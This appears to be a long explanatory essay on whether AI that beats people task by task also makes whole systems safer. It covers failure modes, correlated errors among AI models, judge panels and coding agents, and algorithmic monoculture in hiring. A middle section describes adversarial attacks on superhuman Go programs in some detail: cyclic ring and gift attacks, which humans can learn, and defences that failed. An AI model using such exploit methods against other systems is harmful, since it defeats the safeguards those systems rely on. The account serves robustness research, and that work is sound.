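These studies mostly show that AI isn't yet better at every task, not that the task-by-task argument is wrong. They also show that people start to automate a task once AI is good enough at it. For example, Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

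A few employers have automated a role and then changed their minds. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. A month later it apologised and reversed the decision, saying it hadn't adequately considered all the relevant factors when it judged the jobs unnecessary. The employees' union said calls had been increasing and the bank had been offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. In 2025 its chief executive said the company had lowered quality by focusing too much on cost, and it started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

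These two cases are weak evidence, because a firm that reverses its call centre automation is more likely to make the news than one that is happy with the result. There is also no sign that these bots beat the staff at each component task. But the bank's case does show that a firm can misjudge what a role involves even when it could have asked the employees who do it.

### Would a complete list rescue the argument?

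Defenders of the task-by-task argument can reasonably reply that whenever a system gets worse after its people leave, an investigation can find a task they had been doing that the list missed and the machine did worse. On this view, a machine that was better at every task, listed or not, could not make the system worse.

The reply succeeds against every case so far. Noticing, repairing, improvising and questioning the task are all things a worker does, so a firm can add them to the list and test them. It can plant errors and count how many the person and the machine each catch, or stage an emergency. In the invented example, repairing errors becomes a task on which the person scores 95% and the machine 40%, so the machine was never better at everything. When only its own errors matter, the machine does better on the whole job once it repairs more than 80% of them, even if it repairs a smaller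 share than the person does.

But the reply is less useful to somebody who has to decide in advance. It guarantees a better result only if the list is complete, and people often discover that a list is incomplete when something goes wrong. High-reliability organisations assume they haven't yet seen every way their system can fail. A cautious firm could run the machine alongside the person for a few months and record everything the person does that isn't on the list, but the emergency that matters may not happen in that time.

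The reply fails when errors are correlated. Suppose two people check every shipment of a medicine, and each misses 2% of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, about 4 of every 10,000 faulty shipments get past both. The firm then replaces them with two copies of a program that misses only 1%. If both copies always miss the same shipments, about 100 of every 10,000 faulty shipments get through.

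Each copy checks shipments better than the person it replaced, and it isn't worse at any task missing from the list. Even a detailed record of its work would look the same if its partner missed different shipments. The danger becomes visible only when somebody compares the two records, or when many machines fail at once, as robotaxis did in a citywide blackout. The firm could try adding "miss different shipments from your partner" to the list, but a copy can't do that by itself. Replacing one copy with a different program could make the pair much safer without changing anything the other copy does.

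## Do people and machines fail in different ways?

An error rate measures how often a worker makes mistakes, but not what kind they are or how much they will cost. Two clerks might each get one invoice in a thousand wrong. One mistypes the account number, and the bank's software rejects the payment. The other pays a supplier who doesn't exist, and nobody notices for a year.

Rare disasters also barely affect an average. Average-case performance is how well a system does across the inputs it normally gets, and worst-case performance is how badly it does on the hardest or rarest ones. Suppose a machine always fails on a kind of input that occurs once in every 100,000 inputs. This adds only 0.001 percentage points to its error rate, and a test with 10,000 questions probably won't include any inputs of that kind.

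To compare a person with a machine, then, somebody has to count each kind of error separately. Let $r_k$ be the rate of errors of kind $k$, $s_k$ the share of them that the surroundings stop in time, and $d_k$ the damage done by each one that gets through. The expected harm is

$$H = \sum_k r_k\,(1 - s_k)\,d_k$$

In a hypothetical example, a person makes 100 errors per million jobs, and colleagues, equipment and rules stop 99% of them, so one gets through. A machine makes only 20, but because these errors are unfamiliar, the same safeguards stop only 90% of them, so two get through. If every error that gets through does equal damage, the machine does twice the harm despite making a fifth as many errors.

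### Tired people and confident machines

Some failures are typical of people and others of machines:

| | Failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| People | Fatigue | A lorry driver nods off on a long night journey |
| People | Distraction | A nurse stops to answer a question, then gives the same dose twice |
| People | Drink | A driver misjudges a bend after an evening in a bar |
| People | Inconsistency | An examiner gives the same essay different marks on different days |
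| Machines | Unfamiliar inputs | A vision system ignores a vehicle unlike any in its training data |
| Machines | Identical repetition | A program applies the same wrong rule to every customer |
| Machines | Confident nonsense | A chatbot cites a court case that doesn't exist |

Human inconsistency is easy to underrate because people seldom do the same job twice. Exam marking is an exception, and *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews the research on it. In 1912 and 1913, Starch and Elliott found that teachers marking identical papers gave marks dozens of points apart. In British clinical examinations for doctors, the strictness of the examiner alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. In computing education, 28 markers who shared a marking guide hardly agreed, and they were inconsistent even when they re-marked work they had already marked. The paper proposes an AI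 examiner, so its review may emphasize human failings, but Starch and Elliott's findings predate the proposal by more than a century.

Language models are inconsistent too, often in ways that would be odd in a person. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the median model solved 94% of a set of school maths problems in their original wording, but failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved. AI agents also vary from one attempt to the next. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares the share of tasks an agent completes on all four attempts with the share it completes at least once. In the baseline version of the test, the gap was 9 to 11 percentage points for the two strongest models and 24 to 26 for the next three.

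Strong models also make confident errors. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested models on trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up roofs and bridges. When Claude Fable 5.1 failed a problem, it had usually stopped reasoning long before it reached its length limit and returned a complete but wrong answer. The researchers suggest that it may spend too little reasoning on problems that look routine. Students do this too, but a struggling student often leaves gaps and crossings-out that show the teacher where to look.

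### One fatal error in ten billion decisions

*Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, estimated human worst-case performance from driving. Americans suffer about one traffic death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions. The essay compares this with a text-generating model built with worst-case performance in mind, which was 99.997% reliable and so failed about 300,000 times as often as the driver.

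The essay makes similar estimates for other work. Cosmetic surgery kills about one in 300,000 healthy patients. If each operation gives the surgeon 200 chances to make a fatal error, the surgeon makes one in about 60 million chances. The essay admits that these estimates are rough. Its account of the technology is also dated, because it set out to explain why driverless cars were still in testing, and robotaxis have since gone into service. It mainly criticized researchers for judging models by their average performance, when driving requires a machine to match people's worst-case performance.

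Readers' replies to the essay exposed a problem with the number. Most of the 100 decisions a driver makes per mile are not life-or-death, because another decision can easily correct them if they are wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver gets one decision in 1,000 wrong. That is a mistake every ten miles, and only one mistake in ten million kills anyone. A driver whose decisions are 99.9% reliable can therefore have the safety record that the essay describes, because something nearly always prevents a mistake from causing a death. The driver brakes, another driver swerves, or the car hits a barrier and the airbag works.

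The essay therefore compares a component task with a whole system. The model's 99.997% measures its raw outputs, while the driver's one in ten billion counts only the errors that remain after everyone and everything has had a chance to correct them. A fair comparison would put the model in a car with brakes and mirrors, among other road users, and count the deaths.

Drivers still deserve some of the credit. Another reader argued that people avoid catastrophe more by acting cautiously when they can't classify what they see than by classifying it. For example, they slow down for something odd in the road. Machines can do something similar. The same reader thought that a program for reading handwritten digits could become far more reliable by answering "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2%. A different reader doubted that this would carry over to complicated tasks without a lot of engineering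 for each one. Saying "I don't know" also helps only if there is something safe to do next, and a car in fast traffic can't simply decline to act.

### Safeguards built for human mistakes

Road engineers have spent a century adapting roads to bad driving. Wide lanes leave room for drivers who wander, and rumble strips wake those who doze off. Police test drivers' breath, and the law limits how long lorry drivers can work without a rest. One reply to the essay says that, in tests, people steered more precisely with a joystick than with a steering wheel but crashed more often, because they could more easily give an extreme input by accident. A steering wheel therefore suits people who sometimes jerk their hands. The commenter gives no source, but the example illustrates how average performance can improve while the worst failures get worse.

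Many of these safeguards don't help a machine. A driverless car doesn't doze or drink, so it gains little from rumble strips and breath tests. There may be no safeguard against its own typical errors. If it mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes hard on a motorway when the road ahead is clear, the driver behind, who has learned to expect braking only for a reason, may be too close to stop.

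Offices have informal safeguards of the same kind. A manager who receives a sloppy report checks the sums, because people who are careless about presentation are often careless about numbers. A language model can write a polished report that contains a badly wrong number. A manager who checks only sloppy reports would miss that error, even if the model made fewer errors than the staff.

The choice of jobs also favours people. One reader argued that if people weren't reliable at these tasks, the tasks wouldn't exist or would be less demanding. Hospitals, for example, don't require nurses to multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads. A machine that takes over an existing job therefore works within a division of labour that avoids human weaknesses but doesn't account for the machine's.

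Here the harm comes from surroundings that stay the same when a machine replaces a person, whereas part of the case against the task-by-task argument was that they might change. The harm needn't be permanent, since the surroundings can be changed. Another reply is that human errors caused catastrophes in the early years of nuclear power and space exploration, until engineers redesigned the work to make such errors less likely. Engineers could do the same for machines, by giving them wider gaps in traffic or having a separate program check their figures. But they can design safeguards only against errors they have seen or thought of, which may not include a new machine's rarest ones.

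### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The board game Go provides the clearest example of a machine that is far better than people on average but fails where a beginner wouldn't. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and each tries to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest program anyone can download, learned the game mostly by playing against itself.

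In ordinary play, the Go program KataGo is well ahead of every human. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one, but with a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Many experts had thought he would do well to win even one game. Shin said beforehand that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

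Yet a weak player can beat KataGo by playing strangely. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's neural network for its response to any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games, but only against a version that didn't look ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the corrected program and got a much more serious attack.

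In this cyclic attack, the adversary starts with a small group of stones, gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around it, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. For most of the game it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

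Looking further ahead helps KataGo, but not enough. With 4,096 positions examined per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|
| None beyond the current one | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

At ten million positions, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

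The adversary is bad at Go and loses to ordinary amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These players can't be ranked on a single scale of playing strength, so "better at Go" depends on the opponent.

People can use the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it by studying the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. The attack also works on several other leading Go programs. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals had practised with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

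### Did the defences work?

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions in which the cyclic attack had already begun. The original adversary soon won almost no games. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against an improved KataGo network, and it won 47% of games using a slightly different ring of stones, with KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

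*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence again and tried two more. A newly trained attacker won 91% of games against KataGo's strongest network from the end of 2023 without using a ring. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, although a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids that. The attack works less well when KataGo searches deeply. KataGo's developers added examples of the new attacks to its training, but another cyclic attacker still won 56% of games against a network from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

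The researchers then trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against, but lost 81% of games to a new attacker that had needed less than 5% as much computing power to train. The training still gave some protection, because the new attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move. However, the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% of games even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

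Finally, Tseng and colleagues replaced the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results. KataGo's developer had suspected that this made large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but it still lost 78% of games to a cyclic attacker. They now suspect the training method, since a program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter such rings.

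KataGo moved to transformers in 2026, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, and the newest network Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so we don't know whether the current one is still vulnerable to the ring. Their own transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design has fixed the problem.

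Despite the attacks, KataGo is still a better guide than Shin to the best move in a normal game. Its weakness matters when an opponent goes looking for it. Fraudsters will try one trick after another until something gets past a bank's automated checks, whereas a firm that automates weather forecasts has no such opponent. Wang and colleagues had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because they train against an opponent in every game.

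### Easy questions and hard theorems

Language models have weak spots that show up even when no one is attacking them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

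The Google researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, but not reliably. Kelly and colleagues use "ceiling" for the best a model can do and "floor" for what it does every time.

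Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

Part of the fall from 97% to 86% comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. Anyone who is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will manage that only about 89% of the time. People would also score lower under this rule. Kelly and colleagues describe the questions as ones that a majority of people can answer, which is a lower standard than answering correctly every time. They also kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The scores therefore don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks in general.

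They also don't cast doubt on what AI has achieved in mathematics. The same paper mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A proof that passes is correct no matter how many attempts failed before it, so a model whose best attempts are very good can prove great theorems even if its worst are poor. Lean is a safeguard suited to the errors that models make, but no such checker exists for counting mugs or for most office work.

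The exam does undermine the inference that someone who can do a hard thing can also do the easy things around it. That inference works well for people, and employers rely on it whenever they hire by qualification. Nobody tests whether a mathematician can read a sign, because one who can see well enough almost certainly can. An employer who assumes that a model can read a sign because it can prove theorems is using a check designed for people.

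### A strange error isn't necessarily a worse one

Somebody could just as easily write an exam that most people would fail, by asking them to multiply eight-digit numbers in their heads or copy out 10,000 records without an error. Nobody would be shocked, because everyone knows that people can't do such things. According to one reply to the reliability essay, people notice when a machine makes an error that a person wouldn't, but not when it avoids an error that a person would have made. Kelly and colleagues deliberately built this asymmetry into their exam by requiring the failures to be shocking.

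Even the best people have lapses. Shin lost the first game against KataGo because of one bad mistake in a corner, after reaching a winning probability of more than 99%. People also do harm on purpose. A reader of the essay pointed out that a pilot who deliberately flies into a mountain kills the passengers just as ice on the wings would. An autopilot would not crash a plane out of despair, but deliberate crashes by pilots are extremely rare. Another reply cites Wikipedia's count of eight on commercial flights in fifty years, out of roughly a billion flights.

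A familiar error harms its victims as much as an unfamiliar one, and a machine that makes few enough errors can make up for safeguards that stop a smaller share of them. In the invented example at the start of this section, the machine made 20 errors per million jobs and did twice as much harm as the person. At ten errors per million it would do the same harm as the person, and at five it would do half as much, even if the surroundings still stopped only 90% of its errors.

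It also matters which people the machine replaces. Some readers wanted to compare driverless cars with a sober, rested driver. Others replied that if machines replace all drivers, the right comparison is the average across all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, who cause a disproportionate share of the harm. Robotaxis at first replace taxi drivers, who are probably sober. If robotaxi fares are low enough, they may also replace some people who would otherwise have driven home drunk.

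## How can machines that err less often fail more often together?

Shared errors, like those of the two programs that checked medicine shipments, do the most damage in systems that rely on redundancy. In these systems, several parts do or check the same work, so harm follows only if all of them fail.

Suppose three people inspect every part a factory makes, and each misses 5% of the faulty ones. If their misses are independent, a fault gets past all three with probability $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%. The factory then replaces them with three copies of a machine that misses only 1%. If the copies always miss the same faults, 1% of faults get past all three. The factory now misses eighty times as many faults as before, even though each machine misses only a fifth as many as the person it replaced.

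The factory's three checkers catch no more than one would. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause, here a flaw in the program, makes several supposedly separate parts fail at once.

### How much overlap is too much?

The example compares two extremes, people whose misses are independent and machines whose misses are identical. Most real checkers are somewhere in between. Let $p$ be the share of faults that one checker misses, and let $\beta$ be the fraction of those misses that all three checkers have in common. If the remaining misses are independent, then approximately

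$$P(\text{all three miss}) \approx \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^3$$

The term $\beta p$ covers the faults that everyone misses for the same reason, and the cubed term covers coincidences. The formula gives these results, in faults per million that get past all three:

| Fraction of misses in common | Three people, 5% each | Three machines, 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 1 |
| 1% | 621 | 101 |
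| 10% | 5,091 | 1,001 |
| 50% | 25,016 | 5,000 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The machines do better in every row, so they can do worse as a system only if their misses overlap more than the people's do. How much overlap that takes depends heavily on how independent the people's misses are. If the people's misses are fully independent, the machines do worse once about 1.2% of their own misses are shared. If a tenth of the people's misses are shared, that threshold rises to about 51%.

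Adding more copies of a machine hardly helps once the copies miss any of the same faults. If 10% of their misses are shared, three machines and thirty machines both let through about 1,000 faults in a million.

People can miss the same faults without ever talking to each other, because some faults are harder to see. Suppose that a tenth of the faults are hard, and that each inspector misses half of the hard ones and none of the others. Each inspector still misses 5% overall. But all three miss $0.1 \times 0.5^3$, or 1.25%, which is worse than the three identical machines. If $\theta$ is the chance that an inspector misses a particular fault, the chance that two inspectors both miss a fault picked at random is

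$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Multiplying the average miss rates gives only $E[\theta]^2$, which leaves out the variance. The variance is zero only if all faults are equally hard to spot. The eighty-fold difference depends on this being true for people, which is unlikely in any real factory.

### Where shared errors help

When every step of a job must succeed, correlation between failures makes the whole job more likely to succeed, as with the clustered mistakes in O-ring production. If a job has five steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 95% of the time when failures are independent and 99% of the time when they always occur together.

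Both effects can occur in the same factory. Suppose any one inspector can reject a part, and each wrongly rejects 1% of good parts. Three independent inspectors will throw away about 3% of good parts, while three identical machines will throw away only 1%. A factory that makes cheap buttons might reasonably prefer the identical machines, but one that makes brake cables should worry more about the faults that all three miss.

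### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

Software engineers ran into this problem forty years ago with N-version programming, a method meant to make software more reliable. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. The promised reliability depends on the assumption that programs written separately will fail independently.

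*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran each program on a million more.

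Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, that would have happened on only about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed together. The shared faults weren't due to one university's teaching, because all those the researchers initially analysed involved programs from both universities.

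Some students made the same geometry mistake. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points, but it has to allow for both 0 and 180 degrees, and these students forgot 180. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of any problem are harder than others and cause different programmers to make the same mistakes. They also mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

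Supporters of N-version programming disputed the findings, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim concerned one small program. They said their result meant that the method may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. Using five coding tools, 23 models were given the original specification and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 test cases. At least two of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

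That excess looks smaller than the students' because one very bad program accounts for most of the 115. If the 17 Rust programs failed independently, we would expect about five joint failures, but there were 419. Many of the faulty programs used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. Like the students, the agents made geometry mistakes, and changing the tool or the language often made no difference.

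Voting still greatly reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times in a million, while the average group of three failed 131 times when it took the majority answer. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. Voting removed the errors that only one program in a group made, but not those that at least two made together.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) is a broader study, covering 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have given. Groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. So a firm that replaces three human programmers with three runs of one model can expect some gain in reliability over a single run, but much less than if the three programs failed independently.

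For the most dangerous systems, tests like these can't establish whether programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability such software needs. If two programs are supposed to fail together less than once in a billion runs, a million tests will almost certainly show no joint failures, whether or not the programs fail independently.

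### How alike are the errors of AI models?

Different AI companies' models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another set, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

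Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

The random baseline probably exaggerates the overlap, because exam writers include wrong answers meant to be tempting. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found more shared wrong answers than chance would produce.

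Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They compressed the models' answers to a separate set of open-ended prompts. Two texts have patterns in common if they shrink much more when a program compresses them together than when it compresses them separately. The researchers corrected for similarities that came merely from using the same characters equally often. On their scale of shared failure, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167 and pairs with the least similar averaged 0.086. A measure based on the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing by itself.

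The association was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for meaning and ability, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. A firm could use the measure to choose models that are less likely to fail together. But even the least similar pairs shared more failures than expected by chance.

Firms and researchers already use panels of models as judges, which compare or grade other models' work. Six leading models, in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), chose the better of two answers correctly 89% of the time on average, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.44. For $n$ judges with an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

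$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Six judges with a correlation of 0.44 are therefore equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind helps very little, because the effective number never exceeds $1/\rho$, or about 2.3 here. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, where nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

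In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, so buying from several leading companies didn't reduce it. The correlation between a leading model and a weaker one with public weights was only 0.07. But adding weaker judges didn't always make the majority's verdict more accurate, because they made more errors themselves.

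More overlap doesn't necessarily mean more joint failures, either. In the three-checker formula, joint failures depend mainly on $\beta p$, the overlap multiplied by the error rate. If a new generation of models makes half as many errors but the overlap rises from 40% to 60%, joint failures still fall by a quarter.

### Are people any more independent?

Most of these studies measure only machines, but the machines need to be compared with the people they would replace. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives figures for both. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. For human forecasters, Spiro cites earlier research that typically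 found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

The 0.77 probably overstates shared thinking. Spiro calculates an error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast probability. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would be identical on every question. The human range comes from other research, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

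Correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 can still serve as a rough check on the factory. When errors are rare, the correlation between two checkers is close to $\beta$, the fraction of their misses in common. Three people who miss 5% each do better than three identical machines that miss 1% each only if less than about 20% of the people's misses are in common. If the factory instead buys three different machines with an overlap of 0.44, like the leading judges, that threshold falls to about 9%. The range of 0.1 to 0.3 includes the first threshold but is above the second. On these figures, three different machines would probably beat the people, while three copies of one machine might not.

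This calculation applies correlations from forecasting and grading to inspection, so its exact thresholds aren't reliable. The five-fold lead is also invented. If the lead were smaller, it would take less overlap between the machines' errors for them to fail together more often than people do.

People's errors may also become more alike if they consult the same few models. Spiro looked for this effect on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than the eventual outcomes could explain. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it doesn't rule out such an effect.

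### A better algorithm that makes worse hires

Shared errors can cause a disaster in which every backup fails at once, but they can also lower the average quality of ordinary decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this drop in quality can occur in hiring. In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either human, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

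If an algorithm is exactly as accurate as the human evaluators, and the firm hiring first has used it, the other firm does better on average by using its own evaluator. If it uses the algorithm too, it gets the algorithm's second choice, because the first has already been hired. If it uses its own evaluator, and the evaluator has the same favourite as the algorithm, it gets the evaluator's second choice, who is on average just as good as the algorithm's. If the evaluator has a different favourite, the firm gets that candidate, and a first choice is on average better than a second choice.

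As the algorithm improves, its greater accuracy eventually reaches a point where it exactly makes up for the lost independence. At that point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well using the algorithm or a human. Beyond it, the firm does better with the algorithm. The firm also does better with the algorithm if its rival uses a human, because its ranking is then both more accurate and independent of the rival's. Both firms therefore adopt the algorithm.

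Just beyond the point of indifference, both firms use the algorithm, but both would do better if neither did. At that point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm's ranking or a human evaluator's. It would do better if its rival used a human evaluator, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Both firms would therefore gain if they went back to human evaluators together, but neither will go back alone.

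One of the ranking models in the paper, the Mallows model, makes this easy to calculate. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to any firm that hires them. The human evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm can then expect to hire someone with the following value:

| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
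|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if both used human evaluators. Together they hire worse people, even though the algorithm is better at ranking candidates.

The loss is under half a percent, and it occurs only when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather keep its human evaluator. Above it, both firms do better with the algorithm than they did with people. Kleinberg and Raghavan report one example with a loss of about 4%, and another, with three firms, in which the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In another standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference.

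The loss also has a limit under some conditions. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied a more general version with any number of firms and sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg, whereas Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They proved that firms which each choose the advice that suits them best get at least half the total value they could have achieved together. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that the advice is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. The 2021 paper shows that if candidates can have negative value, a shared algorithm can turn a gain into an overall loss.

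### The case for monoculture

Critics of monoculture more often worry about the people it rejects. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues warn in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that if many employers use the same system, the same individuals or groups may be rejected everywhere. A simulation by Kim and colleagues seems to support this. Each of 20 firms picked a language model at random, used it to rank applicants for the same kind of job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random.

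Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think this objection fails. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof, so he knows the dangers. They mainly argue that the number of jobs doesn't depend on how firms choose. If 90 firms hire one person each from 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job, whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A candidate whom one firm rejects can still get the next job, because the higher-ranked candidates have already been hired. Extra interviews do little for the candidates who get them unless the interviews change who is hired.

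Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm does not necessarily make it easier to shut out a whole group, even though only one algorithm has to be biased against it instead of 90. A candidate can end up jobless even if every firm ranks that person second, as long as each firm has a different favourite. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Sharing is worse if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, but if none is, separate algorithms may still happen to exclude a group that a shared one would not.

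This is convincing for hiring and roughly so for university places, where the number of winners is nearly fixed. It doesn't apply to the factory, because one inspector missing a fault doesn't make the next more likely to catch it, and the number of faults that get through isn't fixed. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar exception for film awards, since every jury can give its prize to the same actor.

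They take the objection about information more seriously. Several independent rankings contain more information than one, so separate algorithms can do better than a shared algorithm of the same quality. But real evaluators are not independent. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. Competition also helps, because a firm can profit by hiring good people whom everyone else's algorithm overlooks.

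Another worry, perhaps the most compelling one according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that a monoculture will stop exploring. Suppose everyone chooses between two options by looking at which has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone may abandon it and never learn that it was better. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make that mistake. The paper proves that, over a long enough period, people who share one record are more likely to miss the better option. In practice, many online platforms reduce this risk by deliberately showing some uncertain results.

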